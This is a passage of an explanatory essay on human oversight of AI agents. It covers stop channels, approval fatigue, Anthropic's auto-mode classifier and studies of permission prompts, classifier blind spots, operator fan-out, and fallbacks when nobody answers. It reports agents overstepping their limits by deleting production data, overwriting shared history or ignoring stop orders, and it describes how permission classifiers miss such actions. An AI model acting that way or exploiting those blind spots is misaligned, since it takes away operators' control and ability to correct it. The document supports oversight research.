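An order typed into a chat works only if the model reads it and gives it priority over what it is doing. OpenClaw's list of stop phrases works without the model, because ordinary software checks the message against the list. But the phrase has to make up the whole message, and Yue's third order, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases in OpenClaw's notes. People in a hurry may not remember the right wording, so a button would serve them better.

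Killing the process, as Yue did, works regardless of what the agent has forgotten. The operator must be able to do this from wherever she is, and Yue had only her phone until she reached her computer. Revoking the agent's mailbox access from another device would also have prevented further deletions. Carey's argument for a small shutdown module that designers can verify applies here too, since such a module works even if the agent forgets or misunderstands its instructions.

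A stop channel also works only if the operator has time to use it, and Lemkin had none, while Yue had several minutes. The storage agent could move files to a holding folder that separate software empties a day later. The head of IT would then have a day to stop the deletion, provided her stop order halts that software as well as the agent.

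## Can a person keep paying attention to an agent that is usually right?

An operator can stop an agent only if she notices a problem, and she can refuse a bad request only if she reads it. When the agent is usually right, she has little reason to watch it closely or read its requests. If 59 of the storage agent's 60 requests are harmless, the head of IT soon comes to expect that reading a request won't change her answer, and she will be right about this more often as the agent improves.

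### Watching a machine that works

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that when engineers automate most of a job, human operators keep the parts the engineers could not automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators get worse at the job because they no longer do it, yet they have to step in at the hardest moments. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than they did before automation.

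People also find it hard to keep watching. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch, had people watch a blank clock face. Its pointer moved one step a second and, 12 times in each half hour, jumped two steps at once. The participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that.

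Mackworth's subjects had nothing else to do, whereas people usually hand work to an agent so that they can do something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. People whose system had constant reliability noticed about 33% of its failures, while those whose system varied in reliability noticed 82%. When people only had to monitor the engine gauges, they missed few failures.

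Researchers call this kind of inattention complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that it affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated aid suggests.

Someone who does notice a failure may still be slow to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose driving routes with an expert system that handled varying amounts of the decision, and then made the system fail. People who had relied on it took longer to decide and had understood less of the situation, though the loss was smaller for those who had kept part of the decision. This may not hold everywhere, since Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the expected trade-off, in which more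 automation helps routine work but hurts people's performance when it fails.

### Why people miss rare targets

Dangerous requests are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

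Experts show the same pattern. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes how Wolfe's group had radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the group then slipped the same cases into their hospital's normal screening work over many months. In normal screening, only three or four women in every thousand have breast cancer. There, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in those 100 cases, more than double the rate in the first test, and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

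The effect does not always appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratory studies with radiologists had produced mixed results. It also describes recent experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, in which the effect appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. People seem to use that feedback to work out how rare targets are, and then require more evidence before reporting one.

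Some misses are response errors. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers take back their last answer, most of the effect disappeared, but many misses remained in later work with more complicated images. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and concluded, in the words of their title, that *low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

An operator answering approval prompts gets one-sided feedback, because each time she says yes and nothing breaks, she has more reason to expect the next request to be fine. A holding folder would let her undo a wrong click if she noticed it, but it wouldn't help if she never read the prompt.

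Obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither making people wait before they answered nor using an eye tracker to show them which areas they had not searched removed the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

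Becker and colleagues confirmed the benefit with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. Spreading known targets through the work helped as much as showing them in a burst. In another experiment, though, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Fake requests to wipe a production database might therefore make the head of IT better at spotting such requests without helping her notice one that involves a folder of invoices. They could still show whether she was reading the requests.

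### What 1,053 testers approved

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing those prompts with "auto mode", in which a separate model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions that could do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change, including a large experiment on how people answer approval prompts.

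A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

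Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. If every command had needed approval from both, 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point to what auto mode blocked alone. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, which suggests that what made those commands hard for auto mode to catch often made them hard for people to catch too.

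Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report assigning the timing at random. If people who rush also get through more prompts, haste could explain part of the drop.

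The testers also had less to lose than a real operator because they were not working on their own projects. If they believed the test environment held nothing valuable, they may have approved commands they would refuse at work. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, so the results could be biased in either direction. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, which means a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic tested false alarms separately, on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. An earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

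In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most requests are presumably fine. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to judge, because a plan describes what the agent is going to do and the user knows whether she wants that.

A permission prompt usually shows a single command, which may not reveal what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper traces 105 of 290 reports partly to users' review. In 80 of them the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey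 of approval designs, finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on one line, gives the reviewer the least information.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using data from users who had agreed to share it. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had their own projects at stake, but they had also chosen their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they do not show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

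In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps does not keep them safe. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks through malicious content. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

### When bad requests are common

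People think they read more carefully than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of them answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though experienced users also tend to interrupt a running agent more. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

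Reviewers do much better when bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the 34 people who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

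In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. For instance, an agent allowed to send an auditor only summary totals asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. Plain prompts don't show that a request breaks a restriction, and the 20 people who saw them blocked 45% of the forbidden requests.

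| Study | Bad requests | Share blocked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The pattern fits the research on rare targets, but the studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause. They also define "bad" differently. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task had not called for it, and 30 of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of them may have wanted the agent to make the call, in which case approving it would not be a mistake by the standard of current intent.

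Yan also let some participants set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they were asked about. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to decide on every action. Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random, but the result gives little support to the idea that operators will use standing rules to settle decisions before they get tired.

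### How much a weak reviewer adds

The earlier off-switch calculation assumed that the operator was equally likely to err in either direction. People answering routine prompts err mostly by saying yes, so it helps to separate the two kinds of error. Suppose an action has a probability p of being good and worth G, and otherwise costs L. If the reviewer blocks a share c of bad actions and a share b of good ones, asking her instead of simply acting changes the expected value by

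(1 − p)cL − pbG.

In the earlier example, a deletion had a 0.95 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.05 chance of being worth −20, so acting without asking was worth 8.5 on average. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad deletions and never blocks a good one adds 0.05 × 0.136 × 20 = 0.136, before subtracting the time she spends. If one unit is worth a minute of her time, the gain is worth about eight seconds. Hossain's participants took a median of 16 seconds over a plain prompt, so at that speed asking would lose more than it gained. Refusing more than about 1.4% of the good deletions would also cancel the gain.

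The table shows the formula's results for other reviewers if we ignore the time they take and assume that Anthropic's testers never block a good deletion. The fourth row is for a more informative prompt that Hossain and colleagues designed.

| Reviewer | Bad actions blocked | Good actions blocked | Change from acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0% | +0.05 |
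| Anthropic's testers, average | 13.6% | 0% | +0.14 |
| Hossain's participants, plain prompt | 45% | 8.3% | −0.34 |
| Hossain's participants, informative prompt | 75.8% | 14.2% | −0.59 |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.4% | +0.85 |

Hossain's participants do badly in this calculation because good deletions outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so refusing even a few good ones has a large effect on the result. This is somewhat unfair to them, because half the requests they saw were forbidden and they had reason to be suspicious. If bad requests were rare, they would probably refuse fewer good ones, though they would then also miss more bad ones. The formula also counts a refused deletion as lost for good, but a real agent could explain itself and ask again.

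When the stakes are higher, asking a weak reviewer helps only within a narrow range of losses. If the loss from the bad deletion were 190 instead of 20, acting alone would be worth nothing on average, and asking the average tester would add about 1.3. Above a loss of about 220, asking her would do more harm than good on average because she would approve too many bad deletions, so the agent should leave the folder alone.

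### Supporting the reviewer or replacing her

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An operator who spends her days approving an agent's work gets less practice at doing that work herself, understands less of what the agent is doing and comes to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. If developers then train the agent on her approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage her from looking closely.

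They want developers to design agents around what the person supervising them needs. She might write down her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky step. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show her all the changes at once. Her employer could rotate staff, enforce breaks, stop rewarding sheer output and have people regularly do the work without AI.

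Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They think better explanations would help, but cannot cure the fatigue of a long session and may themselves be wrong. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that measuring how carefully people review amounts to workplace surveillance.

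*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and does not test these measures on people supervising agents. Hossain and colleagues offer some evidence for one of them. Their informative prompt quotes the user's original restriction and states in one sentence what the action would do, given the earlier steps. People who saw it approved 24.2% of forbidden requests, compared with 55% for the plain prompt. Most of the improvement came from having the information at all, since a full log of events in time order lowered the rate to 32.5%. The difference between the log and the informative prompt could be due to chance. The informative prompt also doubled the median decision time to 33 seconds. Nobody answered more than 12 requests after the practice trials, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to their sixtieth prompt of the day.

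Passi and Singh (2026), who observed a computational biology laboratory, argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, seeing what it does, controlling it and stepping in on time. They also argue that the people who build and deploy agents must share responsibility for this oversight with the user.

Anthropic and its critics both think that a stream of approval prompts fails, and one group of critics, Mitchell and colleagues, recommends automated checks for things that need no human judgement. They disagree about how much of the reviewing a person should keep. Anthropic has automated most of it. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for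 individual and team subscribers.

Bainbridge's irony also applies to auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the session's most difficult requests after hours of not following it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which requires the skills that Mitchell and colleagues expect them to lose.

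Research on rare targets provides a counterargument. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. If a reviewer sees only the blocked actions, she will have about five to read for every thousand actions, and about 18% of those she reads will be dangerous instead of 0.1%. She should be better able to spot danger and stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires, likewise finds that sending her every action can be less safe than sending her fewer. However, she never sees the dangerous actions that the classifier allows.

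### What a classifier can know about intent

A classifier doesn't get tired, but it has to infer the operator's wishes from what she has written. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic deliberately hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic also hides the output of the agent's tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

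In an early test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the request did not clearly give. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who read every permission prompt.

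*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifiers in three coding agents on requests that were deliberately unclear about their limits. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The agent may delete only the user's own files, but that limit appears only in the answer key. Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of the actions that went beyond such limits, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help, because the classifier still lacked the rule.

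This is why the same product can block 89% of dangerous commands but miss half of the unwanted ones. A command to wipe a disk looks dangerous whoever the user is. Deleting a folder of old invoices looks like what the head of IT asked for, and only somebody who knows about the audit can tell that she no longer wants it. She knows about it, so her review could in principle catch a mistake that no classifier could, but only if she is paying attention when the request arrives.

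When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, the classifiers approved only 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. In 384 full reruns with the rules included, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. Briefly stating the limits of a job may therefore help an operator more than spending hours approving actions. However, the rules in the experiment were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key, which an operator doesn't have.

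Even a complete rule may not be enough if the classifier can't tell what a command affects. Some commands in the experiment cancelled a job by its number alone. With the rule stated, classifiers that did not read tool output still approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% for classifiers that read it. Hiding tool output protects the classifier from attackers but also keeps it from learning whose job is being cancelled. Codex's classifier failed differently, approving in one run 16 of 30 forbidden actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

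### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Under European law, a system's design must address inattention. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *AI human oversight*, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

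The duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. An agent that tidies a company's storage would not normally be classed as high-risk. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Whether Article 14 already applies to a particular system depends on that postponement.

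The Act calls only for awareness, which is unlikely to be enough because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent automation bias. If a provider displayed a warning about over-reliance beside every approval prompt, the head of IT would soon stop reading both. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second reader may not help either, since Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether double reading helps people miss fewer rare targets.

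## What happens when many agents need the same few people?

The head of IT may read every request carefully and still answer the storage agent too late because she also oversees other agents. While she deals with one agent's question, the others wait or guess. Engineers faced this problem with robots and drones well before anyone ran a dozen software agents at once, and they developed a rough way to estimate how many machines one person can manage.

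### Fan-out

The estimate comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction time is how long she then needs to get it working well again. The number of robots she can run at once, which they call fan-out, is

(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

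Suppose an agent works well alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the head of IT's time. It takes up 4 of every 24 minutes, or a sixth of her time, so she can run six such agents.

She could run more agents if each one worked longer alone or needed less of her time, but preparing an agent to work longer alone can take more of her time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders would use up the time saved. If a fuller briefing let an agent work for 40 minutes but took 10 minutes to write, her fan-out would fall from six agents to five.

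Neglect time also depends on what counts as working acceptably. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can close in on its target at full speed while driving into a dead end, and in their experiments people often stepped in before the robot detected any problem. The storage agent scores well on disk space freed while it deletes the 2019 invoices, so a neglect time based on disk space would overstate how long the head of IT can leave it alone.

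### Why the real number is lower

Six agents fit only if they take turns perfectly, each one needing help just as she finishes with the last. In practice two will need her at the same moment, and one of them will wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

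The waiting time depends on how many agents she has. If the 20 and 4 minutes are averages, and the actual times vary randomly around them (following an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in queueing theory), the average wait is as follows.

| Agents | Share of her time in use | Average wait before she starts | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 4.0 |
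| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 3.1 |

With six agents, the waits are so long that the formula gives a limit of three. With four agents, the limit is four, so she can manage about four at most. That also keeps her busy less than 70% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly above that level.

The table assumes that she notices every request at once. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour bombing missions. The drones' waits averaged 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention. The researchers counted this last kind of wait only when the operator was doing nothing else, so most of the delay occurred while the operator was free to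 help but didn't know that help was needed.

Including the waits lowered the estimated number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. A cut of that size would reduce six agents to about two to four. The 36% drop was for the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

People struggled most with the version that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested how to spread out the work. It was meant to protect them from overload, but they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence for ranking the displays, but it is a reason to test a workload tool before relying on it.

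### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the city, described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply.

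The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 PM Waymo began returning some of them to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood still at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

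Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Unanswered requests did not cause all of these stops, because the count includes cars held up by traffic or by other people's erratic driving. Waymo does not break the count down by cause. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but that figure doesn't show how long the car had blocked the road first.

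The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They could evidently handle the junctions, and most crossings went ahead without a long stop. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks in its early days, out of caution. The checks caused few problems when the fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The ratio is possible because the assistants work as a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. Each one responds to whichever car needs help, usually within seconds, and is then free to help another. Most of the time, the car resolves the problem itself before anyone replies.

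Nobody outside the company can check whether 70 people are enough. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and none would answer, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders have no neglect time to put into the formula.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

A backlog can build up even when demand is only slightly above what the staff can handle. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can clear 140 requests a minute. If 160 arrive every minute, 14% more than the staff can handle, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than four minutes before anyone opens it.

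The delay also outlasts the surge. If arrivals drop back to 100 a minute, the assistants need another 15 minutes to clear the 600 waiting requests. A long surge would slow down somewhat by itself, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. But real capacity could be lower than 140 a minute, since Waymo lets assistants answer only the types of request they have passed a test for.

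On an ordinary day, the same staff would seem more than sufficient. If 3,000 cars each asked for help once every 30 minutes on average, independently of one another, the staff would receive an average of 100 requests a minute. The number would exceed 140 in only about one minute out of 16,000, or once every 11 days, and the assistants would catch up almost at once. When requests are independent, extra requests from some cars are usually offset by fewer from others.

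A blackout makes the requests correlated, because hundreds of cars meet the same problem at the same time. If 900 of the 3,000 cars start asking every 10 minutes instead of every 30, they send 90 requests a minute and the other 2,100 send 70, for a total of 160. Three hours of this once a year would raise the yearly average from 100 requests a minute to 100.02, so a manager who staffs for the average, even with a comfortable margin, would not see the surge in her figures.

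Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. Such forecasts can account for regular peaks, such as Friday evenings, but not for a failed substation. Sharing assistants between cities helps when one city is busy and another is quiet. But during a blackout in San Francisco, cars in Phoenix wait behind San Francisco's requests unless somebody sets priorities.

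### One answer for many requests

Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests instead of hiring more people. In the invented example, it would take 80 assistants instead of 70 just to keep pace with the surge, and the extra ten would have little to do for the rest of the year. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it lacked, so the cars send fewer requests. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner than it did in December.

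The first change works because correlated requests tend to have the same answer. Several hundred cars sent requests that came down to whether the power was out, and one person could have answered them all at once. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a similar problem with rescue drones. When a drone spots somebody in a river, it asks a person to confirm the sighting, and the system passes the answer to all the other drones. If several drones report a victim at once, the person may first have to work out whether they have all seen the same one.

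Giving many agents the same answer also spreads any mistake in it. According to the report from Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. That error affected one car, but a wrongly marked region would mislead every car in it. The person marking a region should therefore spend much longer on it than on a confirmation for one car.

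Marking blackouts helps only with blackouts. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one can't handle a situation, the others probably can't either. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and its cars kept running into situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November the company recalled its cars because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*), as police had done during the blackout.

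### One person and several software agents

Software agents can also hit the same problem at the same time. If the head of IT has 12 agents and the company's login system fails, all 12 may ask her what to do. If she spends 4 minutes on each, the last will get its answer after 48 minutes. A single notice that the system will be back at three o'clock would answer all 12.

Her own changes of mind can have the same effect. The audit matters to the storage agent, the agent that archives old email and the one that trims the backups. On Tuesday all three start acting on outdated wishes at once, and she may hear from none of them, because none has been told that anything has changed. She should send the exception to every agent it could concern, not only the one she is thinking about.

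People who run several coding agents at once already miss many of the agents' questions. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft, most of whom ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. Errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but the interviewees missed these most reliably. Some periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question. One could not remember what they had told the agent in another window.

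Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, logs each session, and shows on one screen which agents are waiting. Sixteen developers used it for one 20-minute set of tasks and worked without it on another. With the tool they finished 63% more tasks per minute, and their peak number of simultaneous agents rose from an average of 2.3 to 3.3. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent. This suggests that it is easier to help people notice a waiting agent than to help them decide what to tell it. The experiment left out reviewing and merging the code, which would have taken up more of their attention.

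The wider evidence on workload is weaker. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers. Those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). Reported productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with a fourth, according to BGR's *New Study Shows What AI Is Really Doing To Your Brain*. The drop occurs close to the fan-out of four in the example above, but this may be a coincidence, since that finding is about tools rather than agents. Overworked people may also use more tools, which could help explain the drop.

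Agents that are almost equally accurate on their own can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A person with time for 100 reviews a day could support about 255 jobs from the first system or 338 from the second.

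### Which question should she answer first?

Suppose three agents working for the head of IT have questions, and she takes 4 minutes to answer each one. Two of the agents have urgent tasks, each with a penalty of 10 for every minute until it is finished. Both have 8 minutes of other work they can do while they wait. The third agent has a minor task with a penalty of 1 per minute, and it can do nothing until she replies.

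If only one urgent agent were waiting, she should answer the minor one first, because the urgent agent would still get its answer before it ran out of other work. With both urgent agents waiting, she should answer the minor one last. Answering it first would save the minor agent 8 minutes, worth 8, but leave one of the urgent agents idle for 4 minutes, a loss of 40.

The right order between two agents can thus depend on a third, so no scheme that gives each agent a priority score based only on its own situation can always choose correctly, as Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, an agent that lacks information can search for it in old records, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also ask and keep searching, then withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Every question an agent settles by itself leaves the person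 more time for the other questions, so it may be worth searching for longer when other agents are waiting. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it loses nothing while it waits.

Finding the exact best plan takes too long with more than a few agents. Wang and colleagues instead calculate how much each pair of agents would delay each other, and use those figures to decide which agents search, which ask, and which the person answers. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the average cost of this method was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask, and the method came within 0.07% of the best possible result.

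To apply the method, somebody has to estimate how urgent each task is and how likely a search is to succeed. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct, no matter how many questions she has answered that day. They also treat each agent's missing information as independent, so their method would handle a login failure that affects 12 agents as 12 separate questions.

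## What should an agent do when nobody answers?

Some of an agent's questions are answered late or never. Suppose the storage agent reaches a folder of old invoices on Tuesday afternoon and asks the head of IT, who is on a long flight, whether to delete it. Doing nothing also has consequences, because the drive is filling up. An agent's fallback is what it does when the feedback it needs doesn't arrive. Each possible fallback depends on a guess about how fast the operator's wishes and the agent's surroundings are changing.

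| Fallback | What the storage agent would do | Assumption about her wishes | Assumption about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Delete the folder | They are the same as when she last wrote | The agent can cope with any changes alone |
| Carry on with reversible work only | Move the folder to another disk | They may have changed, but she will be back while undoing is still possible | Nobody needs the folder in the meantime |
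| Hold | Leave everything as it is | They may have changed completely | Nothing gets worse during the wait |
| Return to a safe state | Finish the current batch, close its files and give up its access | She would accept that state whatever she now wants | The agent can reach that state safely |
| Hand over | Ask her deputy | Somebody else knows them or may decide for her | The deputy can catch up before the decision is due |

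Engineers in older fields have had to choose among these, usually in advance and often in combination.

### Aircraft that lose their pilots

The pilot of a large uncrewed aircraft controls it from the ground through a radio or satellite link. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a lost-link procedure stored on board as part of its flight plan, according to *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

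Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describe the sequence:

1. The link gets worse, and the aircraft waits for a set time before treating it as lost. A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization proposes 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and four minutes elsewhere.
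2. The aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells controllers what has happened.
3. In general, it stays on its current route for a while, so that controllers can move other traffic out of its way.
4. It then continues, diverts to another airport or circles at a chosen point, depending on its procedure.
5. If the link comes back, the pilot and the controllers agree on how to return to normal.

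The two waiting times differ because the surroundings change faster near an airport. At 200 knots, an aircraft covers less than 2 nautical miles in 30 seconds and about 13 in four minutes.

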